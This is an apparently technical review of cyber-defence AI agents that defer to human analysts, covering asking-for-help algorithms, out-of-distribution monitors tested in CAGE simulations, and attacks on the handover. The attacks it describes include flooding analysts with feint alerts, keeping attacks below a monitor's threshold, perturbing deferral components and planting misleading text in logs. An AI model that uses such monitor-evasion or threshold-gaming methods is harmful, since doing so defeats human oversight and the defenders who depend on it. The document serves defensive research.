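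The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives every candidate policy a weight. Occasionally, at random, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that disagreed with the answer. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. Before acting, it finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor instead.

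Hedge limits how many times the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the distance check limits the harm of each departure to L times the permitted distance. Plaut and colleagues permit a smaller distance when there are more rounds, so the number of departures multiplied by the harm of each goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The check doesn't trigger too many questions, roughly because only so many well-separated points fit into a limited space. So both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero.

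An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, for example by switching off every system to keep malware out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in an environment where each action affects what happens next and nothing ever resets. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and act separately. If the agent wipes the file server on the first day, its regret includes the reward lost on every later day without the server. Some older definitions compare the two only in states the agent has reached, so they would not count this later loss.

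The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer every round, and adapts it to receive answers only when it asks. Adding the distance check makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. In the last step, Plaut and colleagues keep the same algorithm and count any drift from the states the mentor would probably have reached as a form of irreparable damage. An agent that keeps this damage close to zero ends up in nearly the same states as the mentor and collects nearly the same reward.

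*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier guarantee of this kind for a simpler world. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, a state that permanently destroys value, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates. Such an action must be safe because the advisor never enters traps. For an agent that plans about H rounds ahead, regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4).

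Kosoy's agent can become better than its advisor, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will perform nearly as well as its mentor. But Kosoy's result assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and an attack nobody has thought of would be missing from that list.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid the finite list by using a theoretical learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate, although no computer can run this learner exactly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, anything new could bring the agent a large loss but little gain, so its predicted value falls when something unprecedented happens. Once the prediction drops to −1, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen proved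 that the agent comes to match the best of its mentors at nearly every step, and that its own policy never sets off a simple kind of event before a mentor has. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. However, harmless novelty, such as the firm's new backups, lowers the agent's predicted value just as an attack does.

### Do the assumptions hold in a network?

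The similarity assumption looks the most doubtful. Suppose two malicious programs send the same small, regular amounts of traffic. An analyst should cut one off at once, but the other deletes files when it loses its connection, so the analyst should protect the files first. Almost identical inputs then require opposite responses. The 2025 paper answers a similar objection with an example from medicine. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would look alike by size alone, but a better description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent needs only the distances implied by that description, not the description.

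This answer works if the difference shows up in the data. On the night of the tax deadline it doesn't, so the analyst has to telephone the firm. But the model assumes that the mentor's answer depends only on the input that the agent also sees. An agent usually hands over a case because the mentor knows more, and here that extra knowledge breaks the assumption. The agent would store "leave it alone" as the answer to a tenfold jump in traffic and apply it to the next flooding attack.

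Measuring distance is hard in any case. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has. They also call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when inputs have many dimensions. If each input has n numbers, the bound on questions over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The winning agent of CAGE Challenge 2 has 62 inputs, which makes the exponent 125/126. Leaving out constant factors, the bound still allows questions in about 90% of rounds after a million rounds, and falls to half only after roughly 10³⁸. The theorem alone therefore guarantees a security operations centre very little, though these are worst-case limits and an agent might do far better in practice, especially if it started with a stock of past cases.

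The mentor in these models answers immediately, so the models leave out the damage done while waiting for an answer, which dominated the cost rule. The mentor is also always available, although Plaut and colleagues list absence as a problem for future work. The mentor may be wrong, but the guarantee then means less, because an agent with zero regret will let the patient thief through if the firm's analyst would have.

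Bad advice can also mislead an agent about other cases. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that received data from unreliable experts. At worst, a mistaken expert did not help the learner, while a deceptive one could leave it worse off than having no expert. An intruder who takes over an analyst's account could act as a deceptive expert.

Finally, the attacker chooses many of the inputs. The theorem based on VC dimension covers an adversary who can choose where inputs are likely to fall, but not the exact inputs. If the adversary can choose exact inputs, the class of policies must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even the rule about traffic levels fails this condition if traffic can take any value, because an attacker can keep sending amounts that fall between those the mentor has already ruled on. Plaut and colleagues showed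 that some classes that fail the condition are still manageable, but left the general case open. The agent also asks more questions when inputs are more spread out, so an attacker can make it ask more often by sending stranger inputs.

### Using up the analysts' attention

An attacker might therefore target the handover itself. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on learning to defer. They showed that small changes to an input can make the trained component that assigns cases choose the wrong decision-maker, or one the attacker prefers, even though the model and the experts are as good as before. The attacker could also overload one expert. Their defence trains the component against the worst change within a fixed size, and it held up well in their tests. But an intruder in a network isn't confined to small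 changes, as long as the attack still works. (A language-model agent is also open to misleading text in the logs it reads.)

An attacker can flood the analysts with alerts without knowing how the component works. Huang and Zhu (2021) call this an informational denial-of-service attack in *RADAMS*. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which are low-effort actions meant only to raise alerts, so that nobody properly examines the alerts from the real attacks. In their model of an industrial plant's control room, analysts may abandon one alert when a more urgent one arrives, and they work less efficiently once too many alerts have come in during an inspection.

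In the simplest version, alerts arrive at random at a rate β, each takes a time d to inspect, and the analyst drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. If the analyst can always classify an alert given enough time, the chance of finishing one is e^(−βd). If the software hides the next m alerts, the chance rises to

e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!].

Only the product βd matters, so doubling the number of alerts does as much harm as doubling the time it takes to inspect each one. With an alert every 10 seconds and 20 seconds per inspection, βd is 2 and the analyst finishes 14% of the inspections. Hiding the next three alerts raises this to 86%, but any of the hidden alerts could be the real attack.

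Huang and Zhu's proposed defence, RADAMS, makes some alerts less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or using a lighter colour. It uses reinforcement learning to work out how many to play down after each category of alert, since its designers can't know the attacker's habits or the analysts' limits beforehand. In simulation it cut the expected loss from an attack by 16% to 20%, depending on the category. The best policy always played down three alerts, the most the experiment allowed, so the ideal number may be higher.

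The benefit disappeared when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the total. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, an attacker with a fixed budget did the most harm with roughly equal numbers of each. The analysts in all these tests were simulated, and Huang and Zhu assumed the costs and inspection times.

The same formula applies to the monitor in the earlier example, which hands over 104 cases a day at 15 minutes each. For one analyst on duty round the clock, βd is about 1.1. If this analyst dropped each case when the next arrived, they would finish about a third of the cases. Adding 104 feints a day would cut that share to 11%. An analyst who finished each case before starting another would waste no work but would fall further behind each day.

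### Staying below the threshold, or flooding it

If the handover threshold is fixed, an attacker can keep every action's score below it, as the patient thief does, so that the agent settles the case alone. The attacker can also exceed the threshold so often that the analysts run out of time. If analysts review a random 32 of the 104 daily handovers, adding 300 feints cuts a real attack's chance of review from 31% to 8%. If they start with the highest scores instead, they may never reach a real attack that scores below the feints.

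Raising the threshold for asking for help makes it harder to flood the analysts with requests but easier to keep an attack below the threshold, and lowering it does the reverse. An attacker could combine the two by flooding the analysts until they raise the threshold, then carrying out the real attack below it.

An agent that remembers the mentor's answers, as in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, has some protection against feints. Once the mentor has called a feint harmless, close copies of it no longer trigger a question, so the attacker has to keep inventing different ones. But the agent also treats anything similar as harmless, including a real attack that resembles the feint.

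Another defence is to make the analysts' choices unpredictable. Suppose an analyst can check only one of two kinds of alert each hour, and the firm loses 100 if it misses an attack that raises the first kind and 50 if it misses one that raises the second. If the analyst always checks the first kind, the attacker uses the second and the firm loses 50. If the analyst tosses a coin, the attacker uses the first and the firm again loses 50 on average. If the analyst chooses at random but checks the first kind two-thirds of the time, the expected loss falls to about 33 whichever attack is used. This holds even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they don't know which kind the analyst will check that hour.

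In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to many kinds of alert and attack over time. They assumed an attacker who sees every alert and knows the defender's policy, but not the outcome of the random draw for the current period. Their program starts with a few simple policies for each side and calculates the best probabilities for choosing among them. It then uses reinforcement learning to find each side's best reply to the other's mixture, adds these replies to the collection and repeats the process until neither side gains much from a new policy.

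They tested it on recorded network traffic with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. Suricata produced about 92,000 false alerts per half-hour, and in the main comparison the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts in that time. The learned policy did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly across alert types. Suricata's fixed priorities did worst, partly because the attacker could choose attacks whose alerts were rarely inspected. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the learned policy only about 5% worse. In a second test, on card fraud, an older method did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy against a simple attacker who went for the largest gains, but was less reliable against one who planned carefully.

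These results probably overstate how well random inspection works. Tong and colleagues assume that a defender who opens any one of an attack's alerts always recognises the attack. Some of their attacks raised hundreds of alerts, giving the defender hundreds of chances to catch them, while a stolen login might raise only one. They also left out attacks that raised no alerts, since no way of choosing among alerts could catch them. Randomising the queue therefore helps against attackers who flood it or exploit fixed priorities, but not against those who stay below the alert threshold.

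For that, analysts would also have to check some cases the agent settled by itself. With about 9,900 such cases a day, a random sample of 20 gives each a 0.2% chance of review, which is almost no protection against a single stolen login. If a thief copies files slowly and the agent makes a separate decision about each one, the chance that at least one is sampled reaches half after about 350 files. The analyst would still have to recognise the theft from that one case. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would improve the odds against attackers who aim to land there.

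Rate limits restrict how many handovers can reach the analysts in a given time. A single limit for the whole centre helps the attacker, who can fill it with feints. Separate limits for each client work better. If no client can take up more than three of the 32 daily reviews, a flood at the accounting firm leaves at least 29 for the other clients. But at the firm, one real attack among 300 feints has only about a 1% chance of getting one of the three reviews. The agent must also handle the cases over the limit. If it settles them alone, the real attack will probably never reach an analyst, and if it suspends every account involved, the attacker can use feints to lock out the firm's staff.

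It seems better to treat the flood of handovers as a case in its own right. A client that normally produces one or two a day and suddenly produces 300 has a problem, whichever of them are real, and an analyst can investigate the surge as a whole instead of opening 300 separate cases.

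## Simulated networks: agents that notice unfamiliar attacks

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor to recognise such inputs and tested it with a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated network. This seems to be the first direct test of the idea in cyber-defence. Their motivating example closely resembles the stolen login at the accounting firm, and they argue that an agent should pass such a case to human experts.

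### Thirteen computers and two attackers

The test uses CAGE Challenge 2, which simulates a network that supports a factory. The network has three sections. The first holds five user computers, the second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational computers and the operational server, which the factory can't run without. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. The attacker starts with full control of one user computer and tries to reach the operational server. On the way, it has to discover other machines, find out what services they run, exploit a weakness and then raise its privileges to full control. Once it controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory with an action called Impact. Each episode, or run, lasts up to 100 steps, and each side acts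 once per step.

The contest has two active, scripted attackers. B-line has the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander lacks the layout and takes over every machine in one section before moving to the next.

The defender can remove malicious programs from a machine, but this fails once the attacker has full control, whereas restoring the machine from a clean copy still works. Kiely and colleagues found that the most capable entries trained a separate policy for each attacker and added a selector to identify the attacker. Such a selector always picks one of the attackers it was built to recognise, so it responds to an unknown attacker with the policy for whichever of these seems most similar.

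### A behaviour tree with a monitor

Samaddar and colleagues started from an agent described in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024). A behaviour tree is a kind of flow chart that a program runs through from the top at every step. Some nodes check a condition and others carry out an action. Each node returns success, failure or "still running", and this determines which node runs next. The agent's tree first checks whether the attacker has changed strategy, and if so it switches to the policy for the new strategy. That policy chooses whether to gather information, set up a decoy or repair a machine, and other nodes pick the exact action.

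Potteiger and colleagues built the tree with genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of candidate programs and keeps the best ones. To save time, they did this in a simpler game, where a firefighter with a limited view tries to stop a fire spreading between trees. They then trained the learned parts in the CAGE simulator. For the final test, they wrote an attacker called RedSwitch, which begins as Meander and switches to B-line at a random moment. The agent's average reward against RedSwitch was 39% better than that of a leading earlier method.

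A designer can add a node to such a tree without retraining the rest, and Samaddar and colleagues added their monitor this way. The monitor examines transitions, each consisting of the state of the network, the defender's action and the state that follows. The simulator describes each state with 52 bits, four for each computer. Two give the type of program running on the computer, and two give how far an attacker has compromised it. 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion states, but only a small fraction ever occur, so the monitor can keep a list of those that have already occurred.

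To build the list, the team ran the agent against each attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and recorded the resulting million transitions, which took about 27 hours per attacker. They then turned each set of records into what they call a probabilistic neural network, which took about four minutes. The network is in effect a table of counts. Given a state and an action, it returns every next state recorded after that pair, with an estimated probability for each.

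While the agent defends the network, the monitor looks up each new transition. It raises a flag if the next state is missing from the list or its probability is at most a threshold, ρ.

No human takes part in the experiments. When the monitor raises a flag, the tree automatically restores the affected machine and the agent carries on. The study therefore tests how well the monitor raises flags and whether one automatic response helps, but not whether an expert would have handled the flagged cases better.

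### From almost no flags to almost nothing else

The team first ran the monitor against the attackers it had learned from. They counted an episode as flagged if it contained at least one flagged transition.

| Threshold ρ | Meander: flagged episodes out of 1,000 | B-line: flagged episodes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

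At ρ = 0, the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in its records. The 1,000 Meander episodes contain 100,000 steps, so if each flagged episode had a single flag, the false-flag rate was 0.015%. In the earlier base-rate example, half of the handovers would have been real attacks at a rate three times as high, 0.045%. Raising the threshold by one part in 100,000 makes the monitor flag at least one step in every Meander episode.

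The paper doesn't state what ρ is a share of. If it is a share of all the recorded transitions, of which there are a million, then a ρ of 0.00001 means the monitor flags any transition recorded ten times or fewer. Meander moves partly at random and so produces many rare transitions, and each episode has 100 chances to include one. This would explain the jump, but it is an inference. If ρ is instead a share of the occasions on which the agent took the same action in the same state, the jump is harder to explain. The agent would have to repeat an action in one state at least 100,000 times before any recorded outcome could be rare enough to flag.

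Another result from the same team also fits the first explanation badly. *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense* (Koutsoukos, 2025) reports on a monitor with a tenth of the data, 1,000 episodes per attacker. It flagged 128 Meander episodes and 13 B-line episodes out of 1,000. A transition that occurs ten times in 10,000 episodes occurs about once in 1,000, and has more than a one-in-three chance of not occurring in them at all. If 782 B-line episodes in 1,000 really contained such rare transitions, the monitor with less data should have flagged hundreds of them, not 13. Either the two experiments differed in some other way, or the program calculates its probabilities differently than the paper suggests.

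Samaddar and colleagues set ρ to 0 for everything that followed. They tried no value between 0 and 0.00001, although a threshold of two or three sightings might have been useful. With ρ at 0, a transition becomes familiar after one sighting, whether or not the agent coped with it. The records include every step at which the attacker was winning. The monitor's flags are therefore only loosely related to q, the agent's chance of being wrong.

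The two sets of results also show how much data the method needs. Increasing the number of episodes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the number flagged from 128 to 15 for Meander and from 13 to 1 for B-line. A simulator can produce the extra 9,000 episodes in about a day, but it isn't feasible to attack an office network 10,000 times and reset it before each attack.

### When the attacker changes

In the next experiments, the attacker began as Meander and switched to B-line at a random step. The agent had a policy and a monitor for each attacker. Samaddar and colleagues report that the monitor raised a flag at the first step after the switch. The tree restored the affected machine at that step and changed to the B-line policy at the next, after which the transitions looked familiar again. Each of the 1,000 episodes had between zero and two flags.

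They repeated the experiment without the restore. The tree still switched to the right policy, but the network kept entering states that were new to the monitor, so the flags continued. This is probably because the agent had trained against B-line only from the start of an episode, when the attacker held one machine. By the time of the switch, Meander might have held several. The restore had brought the network closer to the states the B-line policy had trained on.

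If this monitor had called an analyst when it flagged the switch between attackers, the call would have been close to a false handover. Both attackers were familiar, and the agent could handle the change itself if it was allowed a restore. A designer could let the agent try a restore first and call a human only if the flags continued.

The last experiment supports such a rule. The team removed the B-line policy, the B-line monitor and the part of the tree that chooses between strategies, which made B-line an unknown attacker. The monitor again detected the switch promptly, and there were many more flags per episode than when B-line was known. A few flags that stop after a restore would therefore suggest a familiar attacker, while a long run of flags would suggest an unfamiliar one. The team didn't test this as a rule for handing over to a human expert, and waiting to see whether the flags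 stop would give the attacker more time.

The only "unknown" attacker in the experiment was a script called B-line, which attacks the same machines as Meander with the same kinds of action, in a more direct order. The experiment therefore didn't test the example that motivated it, a stolen password, which would be a different kind of attack. The 52 bits contain nothing about who signed in or from where. If the thief's sign-in doesn't change any of the bits, the monitor can't flag it at any threshold.

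All the changes in the simulation also came from the attacker, so the study doesn't measure how often agents falsely flag harmless changes, such as moving backups to a new cloud service. Harmless changes are probably the most common kind in an office.

For both switches, the team reported the number of flags, but fewer flags need not mean less damage. An agent that constantly restored machines might keep the network in a familiar state while hardly anyone could work. Judging the restores requires looking at the simulator's penalty for them.

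### What a restore costs

The contest scores the defender at every step. In slightly simplified notation, Kiely and colleagues give the reward as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10i,

where h is the number of ordinary computers the attacker fully controls and s is the number of servers. b is 1 if the defender restores a machine at that step, i is 1 if the attacker carries out Impact on the operational server, and both are otherwise 0. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can never win back the computer on which the attacker starts. A perfect score is zero.

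The agent therefore loses one point for each restore, as much as it loses when the attacker controls a server for one step or a user's computer for ten. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), which uses the same penalties, explains that the restore penalty represents the disruption a restore causes in a working system.

One of the strongest entries lost about 14 points to B-line and 17 to Meander over 100 steps. At ρ = 0, one false flag in each of 15 episodes out of 1,000 would lower the average score per episode by a negligible 0.015 points. One false flag in every episode would lower it by 1 point, about a fifteenth of that entry's loss. A restore at every step would lower it by 100 points.

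Whether a restore is worthwhile depends on the machine. Suppose one flag in ten is real, and a restore ends an intrusion that would otherwise have lasted k more steps. On a server, the restore saves 0.1 × k points on average and carries a 1-point penalty, so it is worthwhile if k is more than 10. On a user's computer, it saves only 0.01 × k points, so k would have to be more than 100, which is longer than the whole episode. On the operational server, preventing a single Impact is enough to break even.

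This arithmetic leaves out the attacker's next move. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that the reward itself has the same flaw, because an attacker has to go through user computers to reach the operational server, so losing one matters more than the penalty of a tenth of a point per step suggests. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with sparser rewards restored machines less often overall, and mostly restored user computers. The official reward's penalty for restoring a machine may teach agents to restore the wrong ones.

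Restoring any machine also loses the agent one point, whether it is an idle laptop or the server that runs the factory. The formula has no penalty for lost work, or for analysts' time, since the simulator has no analysts. An agent that could ask for help in CAGE 2 would lose no points by asking at every step, so the contest can't measure the harm from a false handover unless somebody adds a penalty for it.

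CAGE Challenge 4, from 2024, is somewhat more realistic. Five agents defend separate parts of a network with up to 112 computers, while simulated employees try to work on it. According to the contest's documentation, *cage challenge 4*, the employees sometimes set off false alerts by behaving like an attacker, for instance when they transfer data between machines. Restoring a computer takes five steps and disrupts their work. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) lists the penalty for a piece of failed work in an operational zone as normally one point, but ten while that zone's mission is under way, so a badly timed restore can bring ten times the usual penalty.

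The simulator also deducts a flat one point per restore, which the documentation's reward tables leave out. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found this penalty when they audited the simulator. KEEP, one of the two leading agents with public code, ordered about 77 restores in each 500-step episode, and the penalty made up 41% of the points it lost. For the other, H-MARL Expert, it was 27%. Most of the gap between the two agents' scores comes from this penalty. Ranking agents by score therefore partly ranks them by how often they restore machines, using a penalty chosen for the simulator.

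The published tests of the monitor use only CAGE 2. On CAGE 4 it would have to handle false alerts caused by employees, and each automatic restore would interrupt somebody.

### From the simulator to real machines

Samaddar and colleagues warn that the same attacker may produce different transitions on real machines, and the January 2025 slides contain an example. Koutsoukos ran the agent on an emulated network, where the defender's actions run on actual operating systems, with a monitor trained on data from the simulator. In one 50-step episode against B-line, the agent analysed a user's computer, which led to a transition that never appeared in the simulator's records. Under the monitor's rule, this was an unfamiliar situation, even though the monitor had been trained on the same attacker.

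The agent also behaved differently on the emulated network, where it cleaned up about 92% of compromised machines, compared with 58% in the simulator. These early results come from four episodes in each setting, which is too few to say much, but a difference that large suggests that the simulator is a poor guide to what is normal elsewhere.

Some of the differences are mistakes in the simulator. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists bugs in the CAGE 2 code. On certain machines, the defender often fails to see that the attacker has broken in. Some kinds of break-in don't reliably count against the defender's score, and one decoy service is labelled with another's name. A monitor trained on this simulator learns its bugs as normal behaviour, so correct behaviour on a network without them could look unfamiliar.

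### Monitors outside cyber-defence

Listing every transition works in CAGE 2 because the simulator reduces the network to 52 bits. Real logs contain times, addresses and traffic volumes that rarely repeat exactly, so a monitor that flagged every new combination would flag nearly everything. A monitor for such data has to estimate instead how far a situation is from normal. Most research on this uses simulated robots and simple games.

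*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the world works, like a smudge on a robot's camera. A semantic anomaly changes how the world responds to the agent's actions, as stronger gravity would. On the accounting firm's network, a faulty sensor that stops reporting sign-ins would be a sensory anomaly. A new attacker is better described as a semantic anomaly, because the same defensive action now leads to different results. The two call for different responses, since isolating a laptop doesn't fix a broken sensor.

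Nasvytis and colleagues found that the leading detectors, which compare each step with a prediction separately, missed anomalies spread over time, where each disturbance depended on the one before. Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics over a stretch of recent steps, and one version also adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to matter. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) later used just two statistics, the average over the stretch and a measure of how much the latest value resembles those before it. It was about five percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors and used roughly a 600th of the computing.

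Samaddar and colleagues' monitor also checks each transition separately. The patient thief could use only familiar transitions, and the monitor would never check them together.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of detectors. It tested eight of them on nine kinds of fault in a game where an agent lands a spacecraft on the moon. Each fault began a third of the way through the episode, leaving 334 steps to detect it. One measure was the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a faulty moment than to a normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows six of the faults and the detector with the highest AUROC for each.

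| Fault | AUROC | Average delay before the alarm, in steps | Normal moments flagged if the detector must catch 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
| All movements too large | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
| Movements gradually become too large | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
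| Movements too large after one particular action | 0.636 | 334 (no alarm) | 88% |

Detectors found crude faults at once. They were poor at detecting faults in which each reading looked plausible and only its relation to the agent's actions was wrong. A careful intruder would produce faults more like these. Smaller faults were also harder to detect. When the team made the movements only slightly too large, the AUROC for that fault dropped from 0.927 to 0.608.

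The long delays come mostly from one detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, as the CAGE 2 monitor does. It had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors (0.874), but it raises an alarm only when its score exceeds the highest score from a set of normal episodes. Much like setting ρ to 0, this produces few false alarms but leaves anything subtle undetected for most of the episode. A detector based on statistics over recent steps had a slightly lower average AUROC (0.839) but raised its alarm after 49 steps instead of 272. In the cost rule, every step of delay adds to the damage done before a human learns of the case, so the second detector could be the better choice for handovers.

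These results come from one game, with 30 normal episodes to learn from and 20 test episodes for each fault. The exact numbers won't carry over to a network. But even the best result on the five harder faults in the table involved flagging 17% of normal moments, and a detector with that many false alarms would be unusable in an operations centre.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would not show which ones matter. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024) studied how much such detectors add to the safety of a reinforcement-learning system. They found it difficult in practice to tell harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. They also showed that the usual tests can be misleading, because the results depend on how the tester defines "unknown". For example, flagging the firm's new backups is correct if any change to the environment counts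 as unknown, but an error if only dangerous changes count.

### Agents that need less help

One could also try to train an agent to handle nearly every situation it meets, rather than to notice the ones it can't handle. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) does this for changes in the network. An ordinary agent has a fixed number of inputs and outputs for each computer, so it needs retraining when someone adds a computer to the network. The paper's method, TERLA, turns the observations into a graph of computers and alerts, then condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however large the network is. The agent chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate rule works out which machine that is.

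Over 100 episodes of CAGE 4, the average score was −6,650 with no defence and −2,825 with a standard reinforcement-learning agent. Separate TERLA agents for each part of the network scored −2,773, which is no real improvement given how much scores vary between episodes. A single TERLA agent, trained across all the parts and then copied to each, scored −2,048. It had seen more varied networks during training, which may be why it did better. TERLA agents acted on only 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agent, so they would interrupt people less.

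TERLA is a long way from the best agents. KEEP and H-MARL Expert scored about −191 and −131 when Rice and colleagues reran them on the same benchmark. Dudman and Bull note that the top entries in the contest used hand-written rules or kept track of past events, and that their designers built them specifically to win. Scores also depend partly on luck in training. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its published recipe, its scores ranged from −190 to −317.

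TERLA can cope with a new laptop on the network. But Dudman and Bull trained and tested it against the same standard attacker, and nobody has shown that it can cope with a different kind of attacker.

For their audit, Rice and colleagues wrote a more aggressive attacker called Wrecker, which chooses from the same actions as the standard one but with different probabilities. After scanning a machine, it tries to break in 80% of the time instead of 50%, and it keeps returning to machines it already controls to do more damage. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843, about six times the loss in each case.

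KEEP's loss may not be due only to Wrecker's unfamiliarity, because Wrecker is also more destructive. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP further training against Wrecker in three separate runs, and it recovered an average of between 26 and 109 of the 928 points it had lost. This suggests that much of the loss would have occurred even against a familiar attacker of the same strength, although longer training might have helped more.

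Wrecker would also be hard for a monitor like the one on CAGE 2 to detect. It uses the standard attacker's actions, so many of its transitions would already be in the records, only with different frequencies. At ρ = 0, the monitor might raise few flags while the agent lost six times as many points. A detector that compares frequencies over many steps would have a better chance of noticing the attack.

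Rice and colleagues also measured how much outside help improved the agents' results. They used a script in place of a human supervisor and gave it exact information about which machines the attacker controlled. The script ordered the agent in charge of such a machine to restore it, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. Against the standard attacker, this help raised KEEP's score by about 12 points, barely distinguishable from zero, and made no detectable difference to H-MARL Expert. Against Wrecker, it recovered 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. As the cost rule predicts, help made much more difference when the agent was doing badly. A human analyst would probably recover less because they wouldn't have the script's exact information.

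Those figures also depend on when the orders arrive. A restore takes five steps, and an agent can't start a new action until it finishes the current one. The simulator discards any order sent to a busy agent and reports no error, but it still deducts a point if the order was for a restore. When the supervisor sent orders without checking whether the agent was busy, only 61% of them took effect on KEEP and 36% on H-MARL Expert. The share of the extra loss that the supervisor recovered fell to 49% and 14%, respectively.

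Rice and colleagues first took these lower figures as a sign that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct, but most of the difference disappeared when the supervisor waited until an agent was free before deciding what to order. The team also tried storing orders given to a busy agent until it was free to carry them out. This worked about as well as waiting when the agents used KEEP, but with H-MARL Expert it lowered the score by about 30 points per episode, perhaps because some orders were out of date by the time the agent could follow them.

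## Recorded malware: whether confidence scores find the errors

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when researchers had published so much about it. Part of their answer was that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has already seen, and much worse at finding something new. A spam filter works well because it learns from examples of both spam and genuine mail. A detector that learns only from normal network traffic has to treat everything else as a possible attack, even though much unfamiliar traffic is harmless.

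If they are right, a monitor that flags unfamiliar situations uses machine learning for the task it does worst. A designer could instead ignore novelty and rely on the classifier's confidence, as in Chow's rule. If confidence is lower when the classifier is wrong, sending every case below a threshold to a human would catch most mistakes, whatever caused them.

Testing whether confidence scores find a classifier's errors requires real attacks that are newer than its training data. Collections of malicious files are probably the best source. Records of whole intrusions are much scarcer because victims rarely publish them. Researchers have gathered Android apps for more than a decade, and antivirus products have since labelled them. Because researchers know roughly when each app appeared, they can train a classifier on one year's apps, test it on those of later years and check its answers against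 the labels. The apps also show real, gradual change, which researchers call drift, because malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection and ordinary apps change too.

### Comparing a new file with old ones

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to spot an ageing classifier before its performance collapses. Their method, conformal evaluation, compares each new file with past files whose labels are known.

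The method needs a score for how badly a file fits its class. If the classifier draws a boundary between harmless and malicious apps, the score can be how close the file lies to that boundary. The p-value is the share of past files in the predicted class that fit it no better than the new file. Suppose the classifier calls a new app harmless and the app lies 0.4 from the boundary. Ten past apps known to be harmless lie at distances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1. Only one is as close to the boundary as the new app, so the p-value is 1/10, or 0.1. If the threshold for "harmless" is 0.15, the system rejects the classifier's answer and quarantines the app until an expert has looked at it. An app at 1.6 would have a p-value of 0.6, and the system would accept the answer.

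In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set a separate threshold for each class by trying up to 100,000 random pairs of thresholds on labelled past files. They kept the pair that gave the best results on the accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of all the files.

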